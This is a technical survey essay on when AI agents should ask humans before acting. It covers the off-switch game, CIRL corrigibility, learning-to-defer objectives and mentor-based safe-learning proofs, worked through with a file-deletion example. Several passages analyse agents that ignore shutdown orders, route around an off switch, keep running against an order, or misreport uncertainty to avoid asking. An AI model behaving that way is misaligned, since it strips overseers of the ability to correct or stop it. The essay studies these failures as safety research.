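A perfect judge allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so deferring is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0,

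$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

If asking is free, deferring to a perfect judge is therefore never worse than deciding alone, however confident the agent is. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. An agent that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by asking.

In the earlier example of the 800-gigabyte folder, suppose that deleting it gains 10 points if another copy exists and loses 50 points if it was the only copy. If the probability of another copy is 0.9, deleting the folder without asking is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ points on average. An administrator who always knows whether there is another copy would allow the deletion only if there is one, so asking her is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points on average.

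Asking helps only because the administrator's answer depends on whether the deletion is harmful. If the administrator answered by flipping a coin, asking would be worth 2, half as much as acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random answer to a lightning strike that happens to switch the agent off.

### Human error, capability and stakes

Now suppose the administrator makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether or not the deletion is harmful. She allows a harmless deletion with probability $1-e$ and a harmful one with probability $e$, so asking is worth

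$$9(1-e) - 5e = 9 - 14e$$

Asking her is better than acting as long as her error rate $e$ is below $5/14$, or about 36%.

The table repeats the calculation for a more reliable agent and then for a much larger loss.

| Chance of harm | Loss | Acting | Asking | Asking beats acting if $e$ is below | Asking beats doing nothing if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 4 | $9 - 14e$ | 36% | 64% |
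| 1% | 50 | 9.4 | $9.9 - 10.4e$ | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 5,000 | −40.1 | $9.9 - 59.9e$ | 83% | 17% |

When the agent's chance of causing harm falls to 1%, the administrator has to be right about 95% of the time for asking her to be worthwhile. If the loss rises to 5,000, asking her is better than acting even when she is wrong 83% of the time, but leaving the folder alone is better than asking if she is wrong more than 17% of the time.

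The general formula shows how the two limits are related. Let $p$ be the chance of harm, $L$ the loss and $g$ the gain. Asking beats acting when

$$e < \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)g}$$

and it beats doing nothing when $e$ is below 1 minus that fraction. Asking is therefore never the best option if the person is wrong more than half the time. The agent can tolerate the most human error when acting and doing nothing look equally good. As the agent becomes more reliable, the case for asking shrinks and it should act. Higher stakes restore the case for asking, but if they rise far enough, it should ask only a good judge and otherwise leave the folder alone.

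Essentially, only the product $pL$ matters. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 5,000 should ask only people who err less than about 5% of the time, the same threshold as in the second row. Better agents should therefore ask less only if their failure rate falls faster than the stakes rise as people give them bigger jobs.

All of this assumes that the agent knows its own failure rate. Suppose the true chance of harm is 10%, the agent estimates it at 1%, and the administrator is wrong 20% of the time. The agent acts and gets 4 on average, but asking would have been worth 6.2.

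A designer might guard against overconfidence by making the agent less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the agent then defers more but produces less value. Value was highest when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty also reduced value more sharply when the agent had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for claim B because more capable agents usually have more options. They concluded that systems built to let people turn them off will probably be less valuable. In their model, though, this loss comes from exaggerated uncertainty, since an agent with accurate beliefs defers only when it expects to gain by it.

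### Two kinds of human mistake

People may misjudge good actions more often than bad ones, or the reverse. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues allow for this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) and make no assumption about the shape of the agent's beliefs. They prove that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. The printed theorem has an error in its last term, but the proof gives it correctly.

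Let $f$ be the chance that the administrator refuses a harmless deletion and $m$ the chance that she approves a harmful one. Asking is then worth $9(1-f) - 5m$ in the original example. If she approves everything, this equals 4, the same as deleting without asking. If she refuses everything, it equals 0, the same as doing nothing.

Which of the two mistakes matters more depends on the size of the possible loss. With a 1% chance of losing 50, needless refusals matter more. Asking stops being worthwhile once the administrator refuses about 5% of harmless deletions, even if she never approves a harmful one. With a 1% chance of losing 5,000, careless approvals matter far more. Asking is worse than doing nothing once she approves 20% of harmful deletions, even if she never refuses a harmless one. A single figure for human accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether an agent should ask, and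 studies of reviewers need to report both error rates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a more optimistic assumption, which is that people are less likely to err when more is at stake. In their model the person allows an action of value $U$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger $\beta$ means a noisier person. At $\beta = 20$, the administrator allows a harmless deletion only 62% of the time, but she allows one that costs 50 points just 8% of the time. Asking her is worth about 5.2, which beats acting. She would practically never allow a loss of 5,000, so with a 1% chance of such a loss asking is worth about 6.2, while doing nothing is worth 0.

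Under this assumption, a poor judge can still be useful when the stakes are high. But the administrator has to recognise that the stakes are high, and she may not if the folder has an innocent name. Wängberg and colleagues regard this model of error as often unnatural. It is probably the assumption that matters most to the case against asking fallible people about catastrophes.

### Questions that cost something

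So far asking has been free. If each question costs $c$ points of the administrator's time and the agent's delay, the agent should ask a perfect judge only when $c$ is less than the value of her answer. That value is

$$\min\{\,pL,\;(1-p)g\,\}$$

In the three rows of the table this comes to 5, 0.5 and 9.9. The last figure is only 9.9, even though 5,000 points are at stake, because the agent can avoid the loss by leaving the folder alone. In this model an answer is never worth more than the gain the agent would give up by doing nothing. If a job is worth little and could go very badly, the agent should often skip it without asking.

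In *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined a penalty for asking questions, along with two other assumptions of the off-switch game. The game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent works out a person's goals from her behaviour. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or turn it off. When asking carries a penalty, the best policy sometimes takes an uncertain action without asking, though the agent still stops if told to. Freedman and Gleave are not sure whether to call this corrigible. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since an agent that asks about everything would be of little use.

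The penalty for each question also limits how much an agent can reduce human error by asking simpler questions. Freedman and Gleave argue that people judge long plans badly, so an agent could ask about one small step at a time. The answers would be more accurate, but the agent would need many more of them. If each step of a hundred-step job resembles the second row of the table, a perfect answer is worth half a point. The agent should then ask all hundred questions if the penalty is 0.2 points each, but none if it is 1 point.

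Their third change, letting the game last for many rounds, gives the agent a reason to disobey. Suppose it has fifty more folders to check when the administrator rejects the first deletion and orders it to shut down. The agent learns from her order that deleting this folder is a mistake, but learns little about the other fifty. If it maximises expected value, it will stay on and propose the next deletion. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving her another reply, which rejects the deletion but lets the agent carry on. She would use it whenever the other folders were worth checking, so if she still chooses shutdown, the agent can infer that they are not. In this case, adding one reply restores deference without making the agent less capable.

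Waiting can also lose the gain if somebody else acts first. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether agents remain corrigible when several such agents interact. In the folder example, suppose a rival takes the gain with probability $k$ while the agent waits for a perfect answer. The original agent should still ask if $k$ is below 56%. A more reliable agent, with a 1% chance of losing 50, should ask only if $k$ is below about 5%. Competition therefore tends to stop the more reliable agent from asking before it stops the less reliable one.

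### Agents that misunderstand what people want

The off-switch game assumes that the agent's probabilities are reasonable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple programming mistake can lead an agent to ignore a person's instructions. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one case out of ten, the agent's code has a sign error, so it reads the −50 as +54. The faulty agent then expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says.

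The error does harm in the 5% of cases where the code is wrong and the risky action is really worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average however well she gives orders. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty agent is wrongly certain that carrying on is good for her and treats her order as a mistake.

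Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order helps. The person tells the agent to take the safe action and shuts it down if it starts on the risky one. She then gets a payoff of 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, or 0.9 on average. But this works only if the faulty agent can't reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the switch. The agent will take any such route, because it expects occasional shutdown orders.

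Carey tries to remove this motive in two ways. A large reward for shutting down makes the agent shut down every time, even when its code is correct, so the person gets nothing from it. A reward equal to what the agent would have earned by carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the agent's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that total. He argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified piece of code, because people need an off switch most when the rest of the system is wrong.

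The sign error is an extreme case, but it shows that uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent safe, contrary to a common reading of the off-switch game. The agent has to be uncertain about the right thing. Adam Gleave, commenting on his post with Freedman, connected this to what Yudkowsky and others call the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that has learned everything it can about someone's preferences may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. That might be fine if it has learned them correctly, but if it hasn't, the person's protests won't change its beliefs. Gleave still preferred an agent that asks only when it is unsure to one that asks about every small action, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning it is wrong about as often as it expects to be.

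*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a less extreme kind of misunderstanding. In its model, a person gives an order each round. One robot always obeys, while another infers what she wants from all her orders so far and does what seems best. If the second robot's model of her is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes, it does better on average than the first. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The robot that always obeys, like Christiano's Arthur, can't make better decisions than the person it serves.

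This result depends heavily on the robot's list of things the person might care about. Milli and colleagues simulated choices among ten actions, whose value to the person depended on ten features. If the robot's list left out some of these features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. So it is safer to give an agent too many possible human concerns than too few. The website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example had too few, since its objective left out diversity and well-being.

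Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect when its list of features is too short. If the list is complete, one version of the learning robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot can obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and check how often it would have chosen the same action if each order had been its first. If that rate is well below 100%, it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this improved the results of robots with missing features and barely worsened those of the others. Carey thinks such checks are not enough, because an agent that can detect some errors in its model may still be incorrigible when it has others. The trial period is still useful for claim B because it makes the agent cautious when its model is poor and lets it work freely otherwise.

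### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the agent knows, but in practice people rarely see everything their agents see. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that a preference-learning agent shuts down whenever it should, under conditions that include the person never asking for shutdown when carrying on would be better and the agent knowing what she has observed. Real agents often don't meet the second of these conditions.

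Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an agent may then be right not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person. In their *File Deletion Game*, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she knows. The agent has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the agent can tell which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

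| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits for approval. A user on 1.0 knows that the code is worth +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. For a user on 2.0, it is worth −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she approves. Half of users are on 2.0, so always waiting is worth 1 on average.

The agent and user can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user knows this policy, so she can infer that any question is about modern code. She refuses on 1.0, where modern code would crash her computer, and approves on 2.0. The four combinations are now worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4, compared with 1/2 if the agent never asks. Under the best policy, the agent therefore asks half the time, and part of the benefit comes from what the user can infer when it asks.

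In a variant with three equally likely versions and two types of code, Garber and colleagues show that an agent can defer less when the user is better informed.

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the agent should always ask. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average value of 1. If she sees the whole number, the agent should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She refuses B on version 1.0 and approves it on the other two versions. This raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the agent always asked.

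The extra digit helps because she can now tell 1.0, where B is disastrous, from 1.1, where B is useful. But to use it fully, she has to know that the question is about B. The agent makes this clear by not asking about A, and the gain outweighs the harm that A does on 1.1. A designer who measured safety by the query rate would see the rate halve and might think something had gone wrong.

An agent that could describe the code in its question wouldn't need this trick. In the first game, the user would approve legacy code on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0, for an average of 2, the best possible result. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, some best policy always defers. If it can pass on only part of this, allowing it one more message can make it defer less. Language models can write long explanations, but for the first result to apply,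 the user also has to read and understand them, which becomes harder as the agent's work gets more complicated.

But if the agent knows everything the user knows, it never needs to ask. A more capable agent that observes more gets closer to this case, though the user usually still knows more about her own preferences. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice. They also point out that a payoff table may omit part of what the user wants, so an agent that avoids oversight to maximise the payoff isn't necessarily serving her.

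### Training a system to defer

A developer has to turn these calculations into a training objective. The oldest rule, which Chow published in 1970, gives a classifier a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for abstaining. The classifier should answer when its most likely answer has a probability of at least $1-\lambda$, which is 90% when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Chow's rule takes no account of how good the person on the other end is. *Learning to defer* does. In the form given by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of how agents estimate their own reliability, the system trains a predictor $f$ and a deferral rule $r$ together. The rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the system hands case $x$ to an expert and 0 if it answers alone. Training minimises

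$$E\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + r(x)\,\big(\ell(m(x),y) + c_{\text{ask}}\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $m(x)$ is the expert's answer, $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong answer and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of a query. The best rule defers when the system's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the query cost.

This rule differs from asking whenever the system is unsure. If the system is wrong 30% of the time on one type of case and the expert is wrong 40% of the time, the system should answer alone, however doubtful it is. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the expert is wrong 1% of the time, and a query does 2% as much harm as an error, the system should ask even though it is 95% sure. The same rule applies in the off-switch game. In the original example, acting falls 5 points short of the best result and asking falls $14e$ short, so the agent should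 ask when $14e + c_{\text{ask}}$ is below 5.

The choice of $\ell$ determines how well this handles catastrophes. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as

$$c(x,y) = \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the expert is wrong}] + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the price of consulting the expert. Every expert mistake costs the same $\alpha$. A system that scored its own mistakes equally would treat deleting an old log and deleting the only backup as the same error, and would ask far too rarely about the backup. The developer can weight errors by the damage they do, but must then be able to estimate that damage in advance.

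This objective is also hard to train on directly because the choice to defer is all or nothing, so developers train on a smoother substitute. Lin and colleagues explain that common substitutes based on the system's confidence can miss the best deferral rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, fixed this by treating "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. A system that sorts cases into ten categories learns eleven scores and picks the option with the highest score. They prove that the rule that minimises their substitute is also the best rule for the original objective. A system may therefore make poor decisions about when to ask because of how its developers trained it, even if it has all the knowledge it needs.

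These results treat each case separately, but an agent's early choices affect its later ones. Lin and colleagues note that a question is usually most valuable before an irreversible step, because that step removes options a person could have chosen. An administrator can save the backups if the agent asks before deleting them, but not if it asks while writing its final report. When an agent asks may therefore matter more than how often it asks. The objective also needs examples of the expert's answers, so it doesn't cover how an agent can behave safely while it is still learning from a mentor.

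Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model a sequence of decisions in which, at each step, the agent either acts or asks and the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and she is overseeing. They prove that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot make the person worse off. The first condition is that the two are in a *potential game*, where any gain that either makes by changing policy alone raises a shared score by the same amount. The second is that the person does not benefit merely from being asked. The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two identical rewards, but the guarantee is then close to trivial. To test the approach, they turned 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a set of simulated assistant jobs with tools such as email and smart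 locks, into short sequences of safe and risky steps. They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the person, and tested them on 30 tasks held out of training. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. This is encouraging for claim B because it shows that training can produce selective asking at a low query rate. But the researchers had labelled the risky steps in advance for the reward, oversight always prevented harm when the agent asked and the person oversaw, and the "person" was a language model that learned to oversee at 99.8% of risky steps.

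## Proofs that an agent can learn safely by asking for help

Overman and Bayati marked the risky steps before they trained their agent. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such labels and has to learn which actions are ruinous while it works.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example of the difficulty. An agent has two buttons. In one possible world, each press of button A earns a point, and button B moves the agent to a state where it never earns anything again. In the other, the effects are swapped. If the agent presses A first with probability $p$, it ruins itself with probability $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second, so the risk is 50% or more in at least one of them. The agent could stay safe by pressing a third button that does nothing, but then it would never earn a point.

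*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to lasting reward or lasting ruin, so the agent risks missing the reward if it avoids the action and risks ruin if it tries it. Extra compute doesn't help, because the agent can't work out by reasoning which outcome the action leads to.

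Most theories of learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs assume that the agent is reset after every trial or can recover from any mistake. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as a success because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy points out that learners designed to meet such standards in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep experimenting. Developers can accept this in a sandbox they can restart, but not on a company's only server.

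### Why a mentor is not enough

A *mentor* is a person who, when asked, shows the agent what they would do in the current situation. An agent can solve the two-button problem by asking once. But a real environment contains many such choices, and an agent that asks about all of them saves its mentor no work.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) proves that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows in advance which situations it will meet.

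In this construction, situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. For example, the range might be divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action carries no risk, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so asking about one section teaches the agent nothing about the others.

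Suppose the agent makes a million decisions and asks about 1,000 of them. In at least 9,000 sections it can only guess, so it wrongly picks the risky action about 450,000 times. Each of these choices has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but there are so many that the agent's chance of avoiding one altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor in this example follows no pattern, and an ordinary learner couldn't predict such a mentor even in a world where mistakes were harmless. In the same paper, Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can escape the result if the mentor's policy is learnable in the ordinary sense. They give two versions of the condition:

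- The set of policies the mentor might follow has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This means there is a limit to how many wrong predictions a good learner makes, whatever order the situations come in.
- The set has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the policies can produce every combination of answers. The situations must also be "smooth", meaning that nobody can aim them all at one tiny region.

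Suppose an administrator deletes every log older than a cut-off that the agent doesn't know. The VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off would make her delete the newer of two logs and keep the older. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary could always present a log whose age falls in the range where the agent is still unsure. When logs arrive in the usual way, that range soon becomes so narrow that few logs fall inside it.

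The agent also has to carry what it learns from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations $s$ and $s'$,

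$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \;\le\; L\,\|s-s'\|$$

where $\|s-s'\|$ is the distance between them and $L$ is a constant. The agent never observes $\mu$. An administrator can see whether she lost the records, but she can't see that a deletion had a 3% chance of losing them.

### The algorithm

The 2025 paper covers only survival and leaves open whether an agent could also do its job well. The 2026 paper answers that question for environments with infinitely many situations, no resets and an agent that starts with no prior knowledge. It measures *regret*, the mentor's expected total reward over $T$ steps minus the agent's, when both start from the same place and each follows its own path. An agent that falls into Hell on the first step while its mentor reaches Heaven has a regret of $T-1$, nearly the maximum.

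On each step, the agent does the following:

1. A standard learning algorithm weighs many candidate policies by how well they have predicted the mentor's answers, and proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of unfamiliar situations for those where the mentor chose that same action, and finds the one closest to the current situation.
3. If even that one is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks, does what the mentor shows it, and adds the case to its record.
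4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. On a random fraction $k/T$ of steps, it also asks the mentor for a spot check and updates the weights on the candidate policies.

The second step requires more than a familiar situation. If the learner proposes deleting a folder, the agent needs an example of the administrator deleting a similar one. A hundred nearly identical folders that she kept don't count. The agent therefore asks before taking an unusual action even in a familiar situation, where an aggressive policy would go ahead.

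### The three reductions

Plaut and colleagues build their proof from three *reductions*, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into a method for a harder one. A one-dimensional example shows what each reduction contributes. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions, $L = 1$, and we start from an ordinary learner that makes at most 10 mistakes when told the right action after every step.

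The first reduction replaces this constant feedback with spot checks. If the learner gets feedback on only $k$ random steps, its expected number of mistakes rises by at most a factor of $T/k$. Plaut and colleagues set $k = T^{3/4}$ in one dimension, which is about 32,000 checks. $T/k$ is then about 32, so the agent makes at most about 316 mistakes on average.

The second reduction adds the familiarity test, which limits how bad each mistake can be. Whenever the agent acts alone, the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation no further than $\varepsilon$ away. By local generalization, the agent's action is then at most $L\varepsilon$ riskier than the mentor's. With $\varepsilon = T^{-1/2} = 0.001$, all 316 mistakes together add at most 0.32 to the chance of catastrophe. If $d$ is the ordinary learner's limit on mistakes and $n$ the number of dimensions, the general bound is

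$$d\,L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

The bound on total risk shrinks as $T$ grows, because an agent with more steps ahead of it uses a tighter threshold and asks more questions overall. In the example, the bound falls from 32% to 1% over $10^{12}$ decisions.

The third reduction turns the survival bound into a bound on lost reward without changing the algorithm. The agent never observes $\mu$, so its behaviour can't depend on $\mu$, and the survival bound holds for every $\mu$ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose versions of $\mu$ that describe where actions lead, and use them to show that the agent visits much the same situations as the mentor would. Total regret is then at most $T+1$ times the survival bound. The factor is large because a catastrophe on the first step loses the reward from every later step. In the example, the agent loses at most about 0.32 points per step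 over a million steps, out of a maximum of 1, and at most about 0.01 per step over $10^{12}$ steps.

Regret and the number of questions therefore both grow more slowly than time, so average regret and the query rate approach zero as a job gets longer. But a 32% bound on extra risk is poor protection for a customer database. With ten dimensions and the same learner, the bound exceeds 100% at a million steps and doesn't fall to 1% until $10^{66}$ steps.

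### How many questions the proof allows

The bound on the number of questions, leaving out constants, is

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

For a million steps and one dimension this is $10^{4.5}$, or about 32,000. For ten dimensions it is about 530,000.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Query rate over a million steps | Query rate over a billion steps | Job length at which the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
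| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 0.6% | $10^8$ steps |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 39% | $10^{44}$ steps |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% | 90% | $10^{404}$ steps |

In a varied environment, an agent can satisfy the theorem and still ask about most of its decisions throughout any practical run. Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions, $n$, is large. The constants make this worse, because one of them is the greatest distance between situations raised to the power $n$. If that distance is 2 and there are ten dimensions, the factor is 1,024 and the bound exceeds the number of decisions, so it doesn't limit how often the agent asks.

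These are worst-case ceilings, however, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions. The proofs are still improving. For a million steps in one dimension, the 2025 paper's ceiling was about 100,000 questions, three times the current ceiling.

Most of the questions in the table are spot checks. The familiarity test alone accounts for at most $T^{n/(n+1)}$ questions, again ignoring constants, which is 1,000 in one dimension and about 285,000 in ten. The agent has to wait for an answer when a situation is unfamiliar, but on a spot check it takes its own action whatever the mentor says. It could therefore probably carry on and learn from the answer later, although the proof assumes that every answer arrives immediately.

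If each decision takes three seconds and each answer five minutes, as assumed earlier, a 1% overhead allows one question per ten thousand decisions. In one dimension, the familiarity test gets down to that rate on jobs of $10^8$ decisions, about ten years of work for one agent. In ten dimensions, the job would need $10^{44}$ decisions.

The number of dimensions depends on how the agent represents a situation. A folder has thousands of properties, but whether the administrator would delete it may depend on just three, such as its age, its owner and the number of other copies. Going from ten dimensions to three lowers the upper bound on questions over a million steps from 530,000 to about 180,000. If training compute produces better representations, an agent can ask fewer questions without becoming less cautious, a possibility that claim A omits.

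Learning is slow in many dimensions whether or not mistakes are dangerous, so caution only partly explains the slow learning. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with exactly the same exponent in 2012 for environments where the learner can recover from every mistake.

### Agents that can outdo their mentors

Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only to predict its mentor. It never observes a reward, so it can't learn that another action would be better than the mentor's. Two older designs don't have this limit.

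*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. It is more likely to hand control to its mentor when the mentor seems able to get much more reward than this plan's worst case, and it always does so when every plan has a worst case of zero.

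They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event, even if its designers couldn't describe that event. This is because, for any disaster, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the disaster happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, so no evidence can count against it beforehand. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, and any plan that causes the disaster has a worst case of zero.

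But $\beta$ may have to be extremely high. The chance of failure is at most $1-\beta$ divided by the probability that the agent initially gave to the disaster model. If that probability was one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. Nobody could compute this agent's choices in general, and the proof also puts no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

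Cohen and Hutter show with a simple example that their agent can outdo its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

In Kosoy's design, the mentor, whom she calls an advisor, must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability, such as one time in a hundred. The agent picks a hypothesis that fits what it has seen and follows the best plan under it. It delegates a step to the advisor whenever any hypothesis it still finds plausible implies that the advisor would never take the planned action. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. An agent that always asked would usually do badly by this measure, because it would only do as well as a mediocre advisor.

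The number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a horizon of a million steps. That figure leaves out the constant factors in Kosoy's formula, which raise it to over three million with 100 hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who is right one time in a hundred. The proof covers only finite numbers of situations and hypotheses.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy and requests *rollouts*, or trial runs, of it, much as an engineer might test a script on a copy of the server. It has no mentor to imitate. In a large class of environments with traps, its regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and it needs only about $\log T$ steps of trial runs. Plaut and colleagues point out that both figures can become proportional to $T$ in the worst case, because they depend on how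 bad an irreversible action can be.

| Source | Environment | Guarantee | Can it outdo the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2026) | Infinitely many situations, with a measure of distance | Regret and questions grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | No |
| Cohen and Hutter | Almost any, if the agent's models include the true one | Matches the mentor and stops asking eventually, at no stated rate | Yes |
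| Kosoy | Finite situations and hypotheses | Regret against the best policy grows as horizon$^{3/4}$, delegations as horizon$^{1/4}$ | Yes |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finite situations | Regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ in many environments | No mentor |

Both agents that can outdo their mentors do so mainly by being more consistent. Kosoy's agent acts alone only if the mentor might have taken the same action, and Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything its mentor would never do. Like a quantilizer, these agents pick the best of what people already do. That could still help a lot, since people often know a good method but use it only some of the time. But this limit rules out the snapshot trick from the server example if no administrator would ever have tried it.

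### What the proofs assume

Every guarantee that involves a mentor depends on the mentor's quality. If the administrator herself causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 decisions, her chance of making a million decisions without one is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent that does equally badly has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it might be better not to use AI in applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known set. An administrator who answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday doesn't fit that assumption, and she is probably least consistent in unfamiliar situations, where the agent most needs her help.

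The mentor has one advantage over the person in the off-switch game: she only has to show what she would do, rather than approve or reject what the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if she could be trusted never to stumble into it herself. Asking her what she would do may therefore be safer than asking her to approve a proposal, although it takes more of her time and the agent gives up any better idea it had.

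Local generalization means, in effect, that a situation can't be disastrous if it looks like a familiar safe one. Two backup folders with the same name, size and age break this rule if the company has a second copy of only one. Plaut and colleagues reply that the assumption concerns how the agent represents situations, and that a good representation would place those two folders far apart. That works only if the agent can find out about the second copy. The assumption can't be dropped either. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and they prove that no algorithm can do this in general, even with a learnable mentor.

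The agent must also measure distances perfectly so that it always knows when a situation is unfamiliar, which is an unsolved problem in practice. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports that in the video game CoinRun, several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking a mentor for help at random. He accepts that an agent with bad goals would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training an agent to have good goals, and doesn't expect it to catch an agent whose goals are already bad.

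How well the proofs support claim B probably depends most on the benchmark for capability. On jobs where a skilled person's work is good enough, an agent that matches its mentor counts as comparably capable, and it is useful if it works faster or more cheaply. The proofs support claim B in principle for those jobs. They even suggest that the bold learner is the less capable one in an environment full of traps, since it keeps experimenting until it can't continue. They give claim B much less support for work that no person could do, including the world-changing plans in Yudkowsky's argument, because the agents in these proofs stay close to what a mentor would do.

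The proofs also don't show that an agent would ask rarely enough to be practical, since their upper limits for varied environments allow questions about most decisions. Those limits apply to an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns only from its mentor's answers, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about servers and backups. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could improve their bounds significantly, but they leave the proof to future work.

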